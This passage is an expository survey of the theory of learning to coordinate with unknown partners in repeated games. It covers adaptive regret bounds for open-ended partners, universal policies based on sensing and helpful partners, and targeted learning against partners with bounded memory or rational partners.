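A partner can be inflexible without holding a grudge. Fictitious play, a standard model of learning in games, has a player count how often the other player has chosen each action over the whole game and play the best response to those frequencies. Loftin and Oliehoek show that a partner who uses fictitious play is not flexible, because the weight it gives to the past grows without limit.

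Suppose such a walker has seen the agent keep left on 1,000 mornings. If the agent now switches to the right, the walker still expects it on the left, and they collide for about 1,000 mornings, until the walker has seen it keep right more often than left. After a million mornings on the left, they collide about a million times. Keeping right earns an average of 1 in the long run after either history, but no single pair of constants c and τ can describe how quickly the average approaches 1, because the number of collisions grows with the length of the history.

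This can mislead an algorithm that lengthens its trials slowly. If passing on the right now has a payoff of 2, because the ground is better there, and passing on the left still has a payoff of 1, the walker moves to the right once more than a third of the agent's past moves were to the right. An agent that has kept left for a million mornings would need to keep right for half a million before the walker switched. A trial of a few hundred mornings yields nothing and makes the left seem better, even though keeping right forever would yield twice as much.

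Loftin and Oliehoek therefore define a wider class. A partner is open-ended if, for each policy in the comparison set, the long-run average earned by following it forever does not depend on what happened before. Every mistake must still be repairable, but the repair can take any length of time. Fictitious play, fixed partners and the walker who copies the agent's last side are all open-ended, but grim trigger is not.

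Loftin and Oliehoek prove that for every learning algorithm there is an open-ended partner with whom it has substantial adaptive regret, even in the matching game. Open-ended partners seem the natural ones to ask about because the best constant action always remains available, so an agent that found it and stayed with it would end up with no regret, however badly it began.

### Settling too early or never settling

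The proof depends on a dilemma about when to stop searching. Suppose first that the partner picks one of the N actions uniformly at random in every round. The agent then earns 1/N per round on average, whatever it does. It may still settle, meaning that from some round on it plays the same action forever. Let x be the probability that it never settles. An agent that explores for 1,000 rounds and then sticks to one action has x = 0, while one that keeps testing every action forever has x = 1.

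An agent that is likely to settle can do badly with a partner that starts to reward an action only after the agent has settled. This late-rewarding partner plays at random up to some round. From then on, it plays a chosen action a* whenever the agent played a* in the round before, and plays at random otherwise. The partner is open-ended because an agent that plays a* from any point onwards soon earns 1 in every round. Playing any other action constantly earns 1/N per round on average.

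To defeat a particular agent, choose as a* the action on which that agent is least likely to settle, which has a probability of at most 1/N. Then let the rewards start so late that the agent has almost certainly settled by then if it is ever going to. With probability at least 1 − x − 1/N, less a small term, the agent is now playing some other action and will never play a* again. It never triggers the reward, so everything it sees still looks random and gives it no reason to search again. In these cases it earns 1/N per round. Even if it earns a full 1 in all other cases, its expected payoff is at most x + 2/N. The best constant action earns 1, so the regret is at least

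(N − 2)/N − x

apart from the small term.

An agent can protect itself by never settling on one action, but then it faces a partner who rewards only persistence. This partner plays at random until the agent has played a* for enough rounds in a row, and then plays a*. The number of rounds required depends on the round in which the agent's run began.

Suppose an agent tries the actions in rotation for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds. Its trials begin in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so a trial that begins in round t lasts t rounds. Its partner starts to reward a* in round 2t if the agent has played a* in every round since round t. This agent never earns the reward because it always switches one round too soon. An agent that always played a* would earn the reward from round 2, and one that wasted 1,000 rounds before settling on a* would earn it from round 2,002 onwards, so this partner too is open-ended.

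A similar partner exists for any agent, including one that randomises. If an agent never settles, the chance that it is still repeating the same action from a given starting round falls towards zero as the run gets longer. The partner can therefore require a run so long that the agent has almost no chance of completing it, and require even longer runs for later starting rounds, so that the total chance over the infinite game stays small. When the agent never settles, it then earns 1/N instead of 1. Since 1 − 1/N is more than (N − 2)/N, its expected regret is at least x(N − 2)/N.

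Write c for (N − 2)/N less an arbitrarily small term. The late-rewarding partner costs the agent at least c − x, and the persistence-rewarding partner costs it at least cx. Raising x lowers one figure and raises the other, so the designer does best on these bounds by making them equal. That happens at x = c/(1 + c), where both equal

c²/(1 + c)

No learning algorithm can keep its adaptive regret below this bound with every open-ended partner. Loftin and Oliehoek state the simpler bound c²/2, which is slightly weaker because 1 + c is less than 2.

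| Number of actions | c | c²/(1 + c) | c²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With ten actions, every learning agent has some forgiving partner with whom it earns at most 0.64 per round, when playing one action throughout would have earned 1. These figures give the minimum an agent must lose with some partner, and even the best agent may not be able to keep its losses that low.

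On the path, where N is 2, c is 0 and the bound is trivial, but counting the same cases more closely gives a positive bound. Suppose the agent has probability x of never settling. With the wrong side chosen as above, the agent settles on that side with probability at least (1 − x)/2 and then loses one half per meeting, so its expected loss is at least (1 − x)/4. With the persistence-rewarding partner, it loses one half per meeting if it never settles, so its expected loss is at least x/2. The larger of these two values is always at least 1/6, so the result also holds for two walkers.

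### How much depends on a partner made for the agent

The theorem fixes the agent's algorithm first and then describes a partner, using the algorithm to decide which action the partner rewards and when. No single partner in the proof defeats every agent. The partner who outlasts trials of 1, 2, 4 and 8 rounds would reward an agent whose trials triple in length, because that agent's trial beginning in round 14 lasts 27 rounds. A different partner defeats that agent.

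The theorem also does not rule out success when the designer has a finite list of possible open-ended partners. The agent can try each action once, in trials long enough for the slowest partner on the list, and keep the best. The designer can make the agent's chance of picking a worse action as small as they like. This method fails for the whole class of open-ended partners because the class has no slowest member. The agent needs some idea of how long a partner takes to forgive a mistake, as well as knowing that it will. De Farias and Megiddo's flexible partners avoid the problem because they share a limit on how slow they can be. Arora and colleagues cite a related result by Ryabko and Hutter, who showed that an agent can learn in environments that allow rapid recovery from mistakes.

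The late-rewarding partner only has to become responsive after the agent has stopped exploring, which doesn't require knowing the agent or wishing it harm. A real partner could do this by accident, for example by being slow to learn. But the proof gives no estimate of how often this would happen, and it allows delays of any length, including ones longer than any actual partnership. Loftin and Oliehoek take the result as a reason to assume more about partners, and propose assuming that they adapt rationally.

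The payoffs are also averages over an infinite game, which makes both the positive and negative results hard to apply. An agent that wastes its first billion rounds and then coordinates perfectly has zero adaptive regret, but it would be a poor partner in a game of 100 rounds. The theorem, meanwhile, concerns losses that never end. A designer who cares about a fixed number of rounds needs a bound for that number, and a partner may not show its best behavior within that many rounds.

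### Partners with limited memory

A limit on memory might remove the trouble caused by partners who take too long to forget. Arora and colleagues prove that it does for an adversary whose losses depend only on the agent's current action and its previous m actions. The agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm, but repeats each action for a whole batch of rounds and gives the algorithm only the average loss for the batch. The first m rounds of a batch may still reflect earlier choices, but the rest show the loss the action would produce if the agent played it all the time.

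Longer batches make those first m rounds a smaller share of play but leave fewer chances to learn. For a choice among a fixed number of actions, the best batch length grows roughly with the cube root of the number of rounds T. Total regret then grows roughly as T^(2/3), so regret per round falls as T^(−1/3). The agent need not know m, but the adversary must forget. If it doesn't, the familiar EXP3 algorithm, which learns only from the losses of its own choices, can fail. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary who repeats EXP3's calculations and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose it. EXP3 ends up choosing at random and keeps incurring losses, though playing any single action throughout would have brought the loss per round toward zero.

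Limiting a partner's memory to recent rounds may not help, however, if the partner remembers its own moves. A partner that remembers only the last round can still respond to a single defection by defecting forever. Suppose it cooperates if both players cooperated in the last round and defects otherwise. After the agent defects once, the partner defects, and each of its defections then causes the next. Liu and colleagues prove this more generally. Their measure of regret equals Loftin and Oliehoek's when memory is unlimited, and in the worst case it then stays above a fixed amount per round. This can still happen when the partner uses only a fixed number of recent rounds, because a player can store information about the distant past in its own actions.

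They therefore require the partner's memory to fade. If two histories share their last ℓ rounds, the partner's probability of playing any given action after one history must equal its probability after the other, up to a factor between 1 − γ^(ℓ+1) and its inverse, where γ is a constant below 1. With γ = 0.5 and ten shared rounds, the probabilities differ by less than 0.1%. If the policy used for comparison also has fading memory and changes slowly, an agent can bring its regret per round towards zero. The proof of this general result assumes a subroutine that finds the best solution to problems with many local optima, which may take too much computation in practice.

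Two further results in the same work use practical methods but restrict partners more. One uses a milder form of regret, which is measured against changes to the agent's policy in one round at a time. For two players, this result requires γ to be at most 1/8. If ℓ is zero, a partner who goes left with probability 0.5 after one history can then do so with probability at most 0.57 after any other. Tit-for-tat and the walker who copies the agent's last side are both far too responsive to qualify. The bound also contains the number of joint actions raised to the power m + 1, where m is the number of past rounds the agent takes into account. If each player has two actions and m is ten, this term is 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million.

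The other method lets the partner respond strongly to a fixed number of past rounds, but the partner must always keep some minimum chance of playing every action and must change its policy slowly. A walker who copies the agent's last side and occasionally makes a random mistake would qualify. The mistakes help the agent because they eventually interrupt any self-sustaining punishment. These conditions seem to describe an ordinary partner more believably than near-indifference to history does, though they rule out fictitious play, which uses the whole history of the game.

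### Partners that a computer could run

Loftin and Oliehoek acknowledge that their general construction may require a partner no computer could run, so the proof may not cover agents that meet only other programs. They leave open whether the limit still holds when the partner has to be computable.

A short program can implement the late-rewarding partner because it needs only two constants, the action to reward and the round in which the rewards start. The right constants for a given agent may be hard to find, but they exist.

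The persistence-rewarding partner needs an infinite list of required run lengths, one for every possible starting round. If the agent is a program and is certain never to settle, the partner can compute each length when it needs it, by simulating the agent with a random partner and increasing the length until the agent's chance of an unbroken run is small enough. If the agent might settle, this search can go on forever, because the chance of an unbroken run cannot fall below the probability that the agent has already settled. There is no general method for computing that probability in advance.

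The two constructions still resolve part of the open question. If the agent settles with any positive probability 1 − x, its regret with the late-rewarding partner is at least (1 − x)(1 − 1/N)², less an arbitrarily small term, by the same closer count used for the path. If the agent never settles, the persistence-rewarding partner is computable, and the agent's regret with it is about 1 − 1/N. So every agent that is a program has positive regret with some open-ended partner that is also a program.

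This argument no longer gives the fixed minimum. With ten actions, an agent that has a 99.9% chance of never settling is guaranteed to lose only about 0.0008 per round with the late-rewarding partner, and the partner that would make it lose much more may not be computable. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a program whose regret is tiny with every computable open-ended partner, but it doesn't show that such a program exists. Poland and Hutter constructed a computable agent that they describe as doing almost as well, "in a certain sense", as any computable strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek's theorem covers that agent too, so that sense must be weaker than low adaptive regret with every open-ended partner.

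## The case for helpful partners and checkable success

Researchers studying how machines might communicate without a common language found that one policy succeeds with every partner, provided that the partner is helpful to somebody and the agent can tell whether it is succeeding. Juba and Sudan (2007), in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, worked out the theory for one goal, solving a hard computational problem with a partner's help. They open with an extraterrestrial who contacts Earth by radio, but they also have everyday cases in mind, such as a computer connected to an unfamiliar printer. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, extended the theory to goals in general under the same two assumptions.

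### The agent, the partner and the referee

In this theory, the agent is a user who wants to achieve something, and the partner is a server that may be able to help. Everything outside their two policies belongs to a third party, the world, including the page that comes out of the printer. In each round, every party receives the previous round's messages, updates its state and sends new messages. An action counts as a message to the world.

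After each round, a referee judges the outcome a success, a failure or undecided, based only on the states of the world. The agent achieves the goal if there are only finitely many failures and the verdict does not stay undecided forever. The repeated matching game fits this scheme if each mismatch counts as a failure. The agent then succeeds if it and its partner always match from some round on.

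A partner is helpful if some policy achieves the goal with it from every starting state. The starting state may be the result of any earlier play, so no mistake can make success impossible. A grim-trigger partner is therefore not helpful. Juba and Sudan explain the need for this condition with a partner who tosses a secret coin in each round and, depending on the result, gives either the right answer to a yes-or-no question or the opposite. This partner is not helpful either, because only someone who knew the coin tosses could use its answers, and no actual agent knows them.

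A partner can be helpful and still fail to help a particular agent. Goldreich and colleagues describe two printers that receive a bit, 0 or 1, in each round. One prints the bit it receives and the other prints the opposite bit. Each printer is helpful, because a computer that knows which one it has can always get the right bit printed. But a computer that doesn't know which one it has and never sees the output cannot succeed with both, because any bit it sends makes one of them print the wrong bit. If it learns whether the last page was right, it can start by sending the bits unchanged and reverse them once a page comes out wrong. It then succeeds with either printer after at most a few bad pages.

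### How the agent can tell

Goldreich and colleagues call this ability sensing. A sensing function turns what the agent has observed into a positive or negative signal in each round. A function that always gave a positive signal would be useless, as would one that always gave a negative signal, so they set two conditions:

- **Safety.** Whenever the agent fails to achieve the goal, it receives infinitely many negative signals, with probability 1.
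- **Viability.** If the agent follows a suitable policy with the partner, it receives only finitely many negative signals, with probability 1.

Safety and viability must both hold from every starting state. The main theorem requires a stronger form of viability, with a grace period of B rounds. From any starting state, with probability at least 2/3, the suitable policy must produce no negative signals from round B on. B may depend on the size of the task but not on what happened before. Safety must hold for every candidate policy with every partner in the class, because the agent has to notice when it is using the wrong policy.

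In the matching game, sensing is easy. The agent sees the partner's action, so it can give itself a negative signal after each mismatch.

### Try, check and move on

The agent needs a list of candidate policies that contains a suitable one for each partner. The list may be infinite, as long as a program can generate it. The universal policy then works as follows:

1. Follow the first candidate on the list.
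2. Ignore negative signals during that candidate's grace period.
3. After the grace period, keep the candidate until a negative signal arrives, then move to the next one and repeat.

Suppose first that viability holds with certainty. If the agent reaches a suitable candidate, no negative signal arrives after the grace period, so the agent never abandons it. If the agent stays forever with some other candidate, it receives only finitely many negative signals while using it, so by safety that candidate also achieves the goal. The agent succeeds either way, even if it never finds out which partner it has. The partner must be helpful from every starting state because the agent may try many unsuitable candidates, and confuse the partner, before it reaches a suitable one.

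With ten actions, the candidates could range from "always play action 1" to "always play action 10", each with a grace period of one round. A partner who always plays action 7 causes two mismatches for each of the first six candidates, so the agent loses 12 rounds and then matches forever. With a partner who copies the agent's last action, the agent mismatches at most once and stays with action 1.

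If viability holds only with probability 2/3, a false alarm may make the agent abandon a suitable candidate. Goldreich and colleagues therefore let the agent return to earlier candidates, in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on. On each visit to a suitable candidate, the agent stays permanently with probability at least 2/3, so the chance that five such visits all end in false alarms is at most about 0.4%.

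For a task that ends, Juba and Sudan used a different schedule, based on Leonid Levin's 1973 work on search. In phase i, the agent tries the first i candidates, running candidate j for up to 2^(i−j) steps. In phase 4, the candidates get 8, 4, 2 and 1 steps. If the third candidate needs 4 steps, it gets them in phase 5, and by then the agent has used at most 57 steps, not counting the checks. Because each run is limited, a candidate that runs forever can't block the rest of the list. Moving the suitable candidate one place down the list roughly doubles the total time.

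### Where checking is necessary

*Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2008) states informally that, for a task that ends, one policy can succeed with every helpful partner only if the agent can verify a suitable version of the goal. This is because an agent that succeeds with every partner in a class must decide when to stop, and the task must almost certainly be complete when it does. Its decision to stop is therefore a safe and viable sensing function.

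*Compatibility among Diversity* reviews a theorem that a check that is safe with all helpful partners must also be safe with unhelpful ones. Goldreich and colleagues prove a version of this for goals that go on forever. Suppose some unhelpful partner can fool the agent's check. Then one can build another partner that responds to short messages in the same way, but helps anyone who puts a long enough prefix before each message. This second partner is helpful, yet it fools an agent that sends short messages. So even an agent that assumes its partners are helpful can't just take their word that a job is done.

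An agent can sometimes check an answer that it could not have found alone. In Juba and Sudan's original problem, the agent has limited time to compute, but it can question its partner in an interactive proof, a series of exchanges designed to expose false claims with high probability. If the agent misinterprets its partner's language, the proof will almost always fail rather than lead to a wrong answer. This works for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input size. Outside PSPACE, Juba and Sudan show that every agent fails with some helpful partner, provided that the class of partners includes every efficient translation of each partner's language.

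For goals that go on forever, sensing is sufficient but not always necessary. Goldreich and colleagues give the example of a courier task with many sessions. A session succeeds if the partner delivers the right message at some point, whatever else it delivers. The agent can run the first candidate in session 1, the first two in session 2, and so on, without ever learning which one worked. If the fifth candidate works with the partner straight away, every session from the fifth on succeeds. A computer could also print every page in both formats if spoiled paper didn't matter. A computer without feedback fails with the printers described earlier only because every wrong bit counts as a failure.

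### What the search costs

The universal policy can be extremely slow. Suppose a partner helps anyone whose message begins with a k-bit password and ignores all other messages. Wrong guesses do no lasting harm, so the partner is as helpful as it would be without the password. But each wrong guess rules out only that one password. If all 2^k passwords are equally likely, this is the search for a single optimum discussed earlier, and trying them in turn takes (2^k + 1)/2 attempts on average.

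| Password length | Average attempts | Time at one attempt per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | about 512 | 8.5 minutes |
| 20 bits | about 524,000 | 6 days |
| 30 bits | about 537 million | 17 years |

Juba and Sudan's first paper bounds the agent's running time rather than its number of attempts. It proves that this time must grow exponentially with the length of the shortest description of a policy that the partner helps. The theorem assumes that some PSPACE problems have no fast randomised solution, as most computer scientists believe. To see why it needs this assumption, suppose the agent's partner never gives a useful reply. If the agent answers before trying every password of some length, a partner with one of the untried passwords would have behaved in exactly the same way. An agent that is right with all such partners can therefore solve the problem without help, which the assumption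 rules out for a fast agent.

Goldreich and colleagues count errors and do not need that assumption. They show that for any goal that requires a partner's help, and any agent, some k-bit password causes at least 2^(k−2) errors on average if the referee gives a verdict in every round. With k = 20, that is 262,144 errors. This bound is about half the actual average because they count errors only in the first 2^(k−1) rounds, half the number of passwords. If the verdict can stay undecided, the guaranteed minimum is only 2^((k−3)/2), or about 362 errors. The search may take just as long, but an undecided round counts as an error only when it begins a long enough run of undecided rounds.

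Other protocols can cause the same problem as real passwords. Juba mentions protocols that start with a "magic string" to identify themselves. The problem arises whenever the agent needs k bits of information about its partner and can learn from a failed attempt only that it failed.

An agent that gets one attempt per round in a 100-round game has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a 20-bit password. Goldreich and colleagues present their universal policies as proof that success is possible, and do not recommend using them in practice.

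### Shorter searches

One remedy is to put likely candidates first. If the agent's first guess about the partner is right, the search adds no overhead, and if it is wrong, the agent can still try the rest of the list. For this reason, Goldreich and colleagues recommend ordering the list by the agent's prior beliefs. The password bound still holds for the partner the agent considered least likely.

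Juba describes a later result, from his work with Sudan, for the case where the two sides' beliefs agree. Suppose the designer built the partner to work quickly with most agents in some population. If the agent can draw candidates at random from a similar population, its search adds overhead of a constant factor, though a fairly large one, plus a penalty for the difference between the two populations. The number of possible passwords no longer matters, because a partner that ignores nearly every agent would not meet the designer's standard. But Juba acknowledges that nobody knew how to design such partners for natural populations of agents and non-trivial goals.

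Another approach assumes that a very simple policy is enough and that feedback arrives almost immediately. According to Juba, he and Santosh Vempala showed that the agent's search is then the same problem as online learning with a limited number of mistakes. Efficient methods exist for a few kinds of policy, such as those that compare a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold, but very little else can be learned this way.

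More detailed feedback can help much more than a better order. Suppose the agent has to guess a number between 1 and 2²⁰. If it learns only whether each guess is right, it needs about 524,000 guesses on average. If it also learns whether a wrong guess was too high or too low, it can halve the range each time and needs at most 21 guesses. Juba and Vempala found a comparable exponential improvement in one of their examples.

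The agent can also make its mistakes in practice, where they do less harm. Goldreich and colleagues consider partners that the agent can reset to their initial state, and practice sessions that have no effect on the real ones. The agent practises on small tasks first and abandons any candidate that fails on them. Under some further technical conditions, the number of errors then has a fixed limit, however large the real tasks are. Zero-shot coordination rules out this method because it allows no practice with the partner.

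### Why open-ended partners are different

Loftin and Oliehoek's theorem seems to contradict all this. It shows that no learning algorithm does well with all of their open-ended partners, even though these partners let the agent recover from any mistake and, in the matching game, the agent can see every mismatch.

The bounded grace period condition fails for the persistence-rewarding partner in their proof. This partner plays a chosen action a* once the agent has repeated a* for long enough, and the required run gets longer the later it begins. An agent that plays a* from any point on eventually matches the partner in every round, so the partner is helpful. Sensing is also safe, because the agent notices every mismatch. But if a run that begins in round t must last t rounds, a grace period of 1,000 rounds is too short for every run that begins after round 1,000. No finite grace period is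 long enough after every history, so sensing lacks the strong viability that the universal policy needs, and the agent can keep giving up on a* too early.

The late-rewarding partner in the same proof meets this condition. If it starts to reward a* in round 1,000,000, a grace period of slightly more than a million rounds is enough after any history. The agent doesn't know that number, but it can list every combination of an action and a grace period. Since it never settles on an action that keeps failing, it is still searching when the rewards begin, and it stays with a* the next time it tries that action.

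Each partner in a class therefore needs a limit on how slowly it forgives that holds whatever has happened before, but the limit can differ from partner to partner. De Farias and Megiddo's flexible partners have such limits on their average payoffs. A partner who uses fictitious play has no such limit, because it takes longer to change its habits the more history it has seen. An agent may still succeed with such a partner, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if a walker without any history uses fictitious play, an agent that starts on the left passes it safely from the second morning on.

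Grace periods also matter when both players are searching. Suppose two walkers start on conflicting sides, and each changes sides after every second collision. They always change on the same morning, so they collide forever. Each would have succeeded with a walker who stayed on one side. If one waited for a third collision before changing, they would pass safely from the third morning on. Goldreich and colleagues make the same point about two parties who each have their own goals. When both use universal policies, both succeed only if each policy is also helpful to the other party. They leave open which classes of policies make this possible.

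### How often an agent can check

The theory covers only goals that are either met or not met, whereas regret comes in degrees. If a partner goes left at random on 60% of mornings, no policy avoids collisions for good, so this partner is not helpful. Always keeping left is still the best response. The designer could define success as passing safely on at least 55% of mornings in the long run, but would have to know that 60% was possible and 90% was not. If the target is too low, the agent may settle for a poor result. In the lever game, an agent that counts 0.9 as success may stay on the tenth lever with a partner who copies its last choice, although any of the other nine would earn 1. If the target is too high, the agent abandons every policy, including the best one.

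Sensing therefore confirms that the agent has reached a set standard, but not that its regret is low. The two coincide in the matching game when a perfect score is possible, because no policy can earn more than 1 per round. In most joint work, an agent that sees its score still doesn't know what another policy would have earned with the same partner.

Even a clear standard may be hard to check at the right time. In Juba's example of warehouse robots, a camera may not have a clear view of the place where a robot is supposed to leave a package, so the agent may have to clear the view or get a signal from another robot. That signal is useful only if the agent can rely on it.

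His example from computer networks shows how much a device's ability to check its success can depend on design. The basic internet protocol, IP, doesn't confirm to the sender that a packet has arrived. TCP, which usually runs on top of IP, does acknowledge what it receives. A device that has to adapt to a new packet format could use these acknowledgements to check its sending. To check that it has decoded incoming packets correctly, it needs a short tag computed from each message with a function that both ends share. The tag is a reliable check only if the format change is simple enough, so the designer still has to assume something about the network.

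Delay makes checking less useful. Goldreich and colleagues point out that a simple policy that relies on verdicts may keep making errors during a long wait for each one. If a task takes months, the agent may have time to try only a few candidates.

An irreversible mistake can also break the helpfulness condition, which requires that success remain possible from every state of the world as well as every state of the partner. A computer that misprints a page can print another, but a rescue robot that blocks the only way into a collapsed building may not get a second chance, however patient its teammates are.

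These examples suggest where the universal policy could work, though they do not show how common checkable tasks are. The policy suits short tasks that repeat often, have visible results and do little harm when they fail, especially if the list of plausible policies is short. Many computer protocols are like this, as are simple cooperative games with a known maximum score. But in emergencies, single meetings and work whose quality is hard to judge, the agent needs to know more about its partner beforehand.

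## The case for assuming rational partners

An agent that cannot check its success may still know something about how its partner makes decisions, such as that the partner remembers only the last few rounds or won't keep repeating an action that earns it little. Assumptions like these exclude many of the partners in the impossibility proofs. To be useful, they must still allow for the partners an agent is likely to meet, some of which will learn as well as the agent does.

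### Partners with a short memory

Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2004), proposed that designers name a target class of partners in advance. Their approach, called targeted learning, asks a learning algorithm to meet three standards with high probability after a reasonably short learning period:

- With a partner from the target class, it earns nearly as much as the best response to that partner.
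- With a copy of itself, it earns nearly as much as in some Nash equilibrium that no other Nash equilibrium improves on. (In a Nash equilibrium, neither player would gain by changing policy alone.)
- With anyone else, it earns nearly its security level, which is the most a player can guarantee whatever the other does.

In the matching game, the security level is only 1/N, which an agent earns by choosing at random. The approach's value therefore depends on how many partners the target class can include.

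Powers and Shoham's first algorithm covered only partners who ignore the history of play. In *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* (2005), they extended it to partners whose actions depend on the last k rounds, such as tit-for-tat, where k = 1. This limit makes learning possible because the same recent history comes up repeatedly, so the agent can count how often the partner takes each action after it. If the partner used the whole history, the agent would see each history only once.

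Even so, the number of recent histories grows quickly with k. On the path it is 4^k, which is 1,024 for k = 5 and about a million for k = 10. *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) proves that no algorithm can avoid this kind of exponential growth. For every learner, there is some game and some partner with memory m for which the learner's regret over T rounds is at least a constant times √(A^(m−1) B^(m−1) T)/m, where A and B are the numbers of actions of the agent and the partner. If both have three actions, each further round of memory roughly triples this bound once m is large.

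The class still includes grim-trigger partners, who need to remember only one round. To exclude them, Powers and Shoham suggest admitting only partners who respond to the agent's moves and not to their own, or who give every action some minimum probability. That minimum affects how long learning takes. If a partner who has defected returns to cooperation with probability 0.001 each time the agent cooperates, the agent needs on the order of 1,000 rounds to tell this partner from one who always defects.

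They also suggest lowering the standard to the best average the agent could still achieve after an arbitrary opening. Loftin and Oliehoek define a similar measure, but show that their lower bound on regret also holds for it when the partner's memory is unlimited.

In *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, Chakraborty and Stone (2010) require the designer to know only an upper limit on the partner's memory length. Their algorithm keeps one model of the partner for each memory length up to that limit. It uses the model with the shortest memory whose predictions agree, within sampling error, with those of the longer-memory models.

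In their example, a partner remembers one round and chooses between two actions. It plays the first action with probability 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 or 0.7, depending on which of four possible outcomes occurred in the previous round. A model without memory must use one probability for all four cases, and the choice that minimizes the largest error, 0.45, is still off by 0.25 in two of them. By their formula, about 770 observations after each outcome are enough to identify the right memory length with probability at least 89%, if memory length is capped at ten rounds and the designer sets the error parameter at 1%.

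One test of the algorithm was a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which the other two players defected if the agent had defected in any of the last five rounds. The algorithm found the memory length in about 2,000 rounds and played nearly as well as possible after about 16,000. When the others acted at random half the time, it needed about 30,000. An earlier algorithm by Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007) did much worse because it explores every possible history up to the maximum length. With eight joint actions and ten rounds, there are about 1.07 billion histories.

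### Why the class leaves out other learners

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) shows that when players value later payoffs less than earlier ones, an agent needs no more memory than its partner to play a best response. But finding that response takes far more memory than playing it. Chakraborty and Stone's agent keeps counts from thousands of rounds to learn about a partner who remembers five. The agent is therefore not one of the partners it can handle, and raising the memory limit doesn't help, because the agent then has to keep even longer records.

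Fictitious play is outside the class for the same reason. Munoz de Cote and Jennings (2010) observed in *Planning Against Fictitious Players in Repeated Normal Form Games* that earlier work on planning against learners covered only learners with bounded memory.

Rational learning, an older approach, has a related problem. Each player starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the other's possible policies, and revises it during play. The agent's prior has to include what the partner will do. As Loftin and Oliehoek point out, what the partner does depends on its prior about the agent, which must in turn include the agent's prior. Priors that satisfy both players are hard to find.

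Targeted learning treats copies of the agent as a separate case. Powers and Shoham explain that adding the agent to its own target class would require too little, because two players can each play a best response to the other and still do badly. For example, if two walkers both toss coins, neither can do better by changing strategy, but they collide half the time.

Chakraborty and Stone's algorithm recognises its copies by a fixed sequence of moves. It begins by playing an equilibrium, and starts a test if the others' moves don't match that equilibrium. If the memory limit is ten rounds, the algorithm repeats one action 11 times in the first test. In the second, it repeats the action ten times and then switches. Its copies make the same moves, but a partner who remembers at most ten rounds and never randomises can't do so in both tests, because it sees the same recent history before the last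 move of each and must therefore respond the same way. Further tests detect partners who do randomise.

Recognition of this kind works only between copies. Two firms could each build an agent that meets all three standards but uses a different script. Each agent would then treat the other as a partner with a short memory, and neither would be guaranteed more than its security level.

### What a rational partner would not do

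Loftin and Oliehoek suggest restricting the partner's reasons for adapting instead of its memory. A partner may respond to the whole history of play if that makes sense given its beliefs about the agent. They outline two ways to make this precise.

In one model of computational rationality, the partner's policy runs on a machine, such as a small program. The partner uses the machine that gets the highest average reward against the agents it expects to meet, and if several tie, it uses the smallest. It therefore behaves in a complicated way only when it would get less reward from simpler behaviour.

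The other model uses cognitive hierarchies. A level-0 player ignores the history of play and chooses actions with fixed probabilities. A player at any higher level plays a best response to some belief about players at lower levels. The designer assumes a maximum level for the partner.

Whether these assumptions exclude a grim-trigger partner depends on what the partner believes. Suppose that either walker on the path can step aside, which pays both of them 0.6. The grim-trigger partner keeps left until the agent first goes right, and steps aside at every meeting after that. Here are its long-run payoffs under three beliefs, each compared with another policy:

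| Partner's belief about the agent | Grim trigger earns | Other policy earns | Computationally rational? | Possible at level 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to keep left | 1 | 1 (always left) | No | Yes |
| Equally likely to keep left or keep right | 0.8 | 1 (copy the agent's last side) | No | No |
| Equally likely to keep left or toss a coin each time | 0.8 | 0.75 (always left) | Yes | Yes |

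A partner that is certain the agent will keep left never expects to carry out its threat. Making the threat doesn't lower its expected payoff, so a level-1 player may make it. Computational rationality rules out the threat because a smaller machine that always keeps left earns as much. If the partner instead believes the agent is equally likely to keep left or right, copying the agent earns more than punishing it, so both models rule out the grim trigger. Loftin and Oliehoek discuss similar beliefs for their own grim-trigger example.

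With the third belief, punishment is sensible because the partner takes a single move to the right as proof that the agent tosses coins, and stepping aside is the best response to a coin-tosser. Both models allow this partner, even though an agent that means to keep left loses 0.4 at every later meeting after one slip. If the partner thought right-keepers even slightly likely, it would do better to test for them before giving up. A rational partner is therefore guaranteed to forgive only if its beliefs give some probability to the kind of agent it has actually met.

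Limiting the partner's level also fails to exclude some difficult partners when payoffs are averaged over an infinite game. The late-rewarding partner in Loftin and Oliehoek's proof plays a best response to an agent who always plays the rewarded action, because a finite delay doesn't change an infinite average. The partner who rewards only persistence does too, so both count as level-1 players. Computational rationality excludes both if they believe the agent always plays the rewarded action, since a much smaller machine could play that action from the start. Giving early rounds more weight than later ones would exclude them too.

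Neither model yet comes with a learning algorithm that guarantees low regret. Loftin and Oliehoek leave that to future work.

### Partners who respond well and get on with each other

Because a partner's results are easier to observe than its beliefs, Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek defined rationality by results in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (2023). They left open whether a single agent can learn to cooperate with every partner that is rational in this sense. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) takes up this question for a two-player game of T rounds, in which each player has N actions and earns between 0 and 1 per round. The players may have different payoffs, and each player's payoffs make up its type, which the other cannot see.

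They make two assumptions about the population that partners come from.

A partner is **consistent** if its external regret is low whoever it plays with. This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no single action, repeated every round, would have earned it more than ε extra per round against the moves the other player actually made.

Two players are **compatible** if, with probability at least 1 − δ, each earns at least as much per round, to within ε, as in some Pareto-efficient equilibrium. A Pareto-efficient equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game that no other equilibrium beats for both players.

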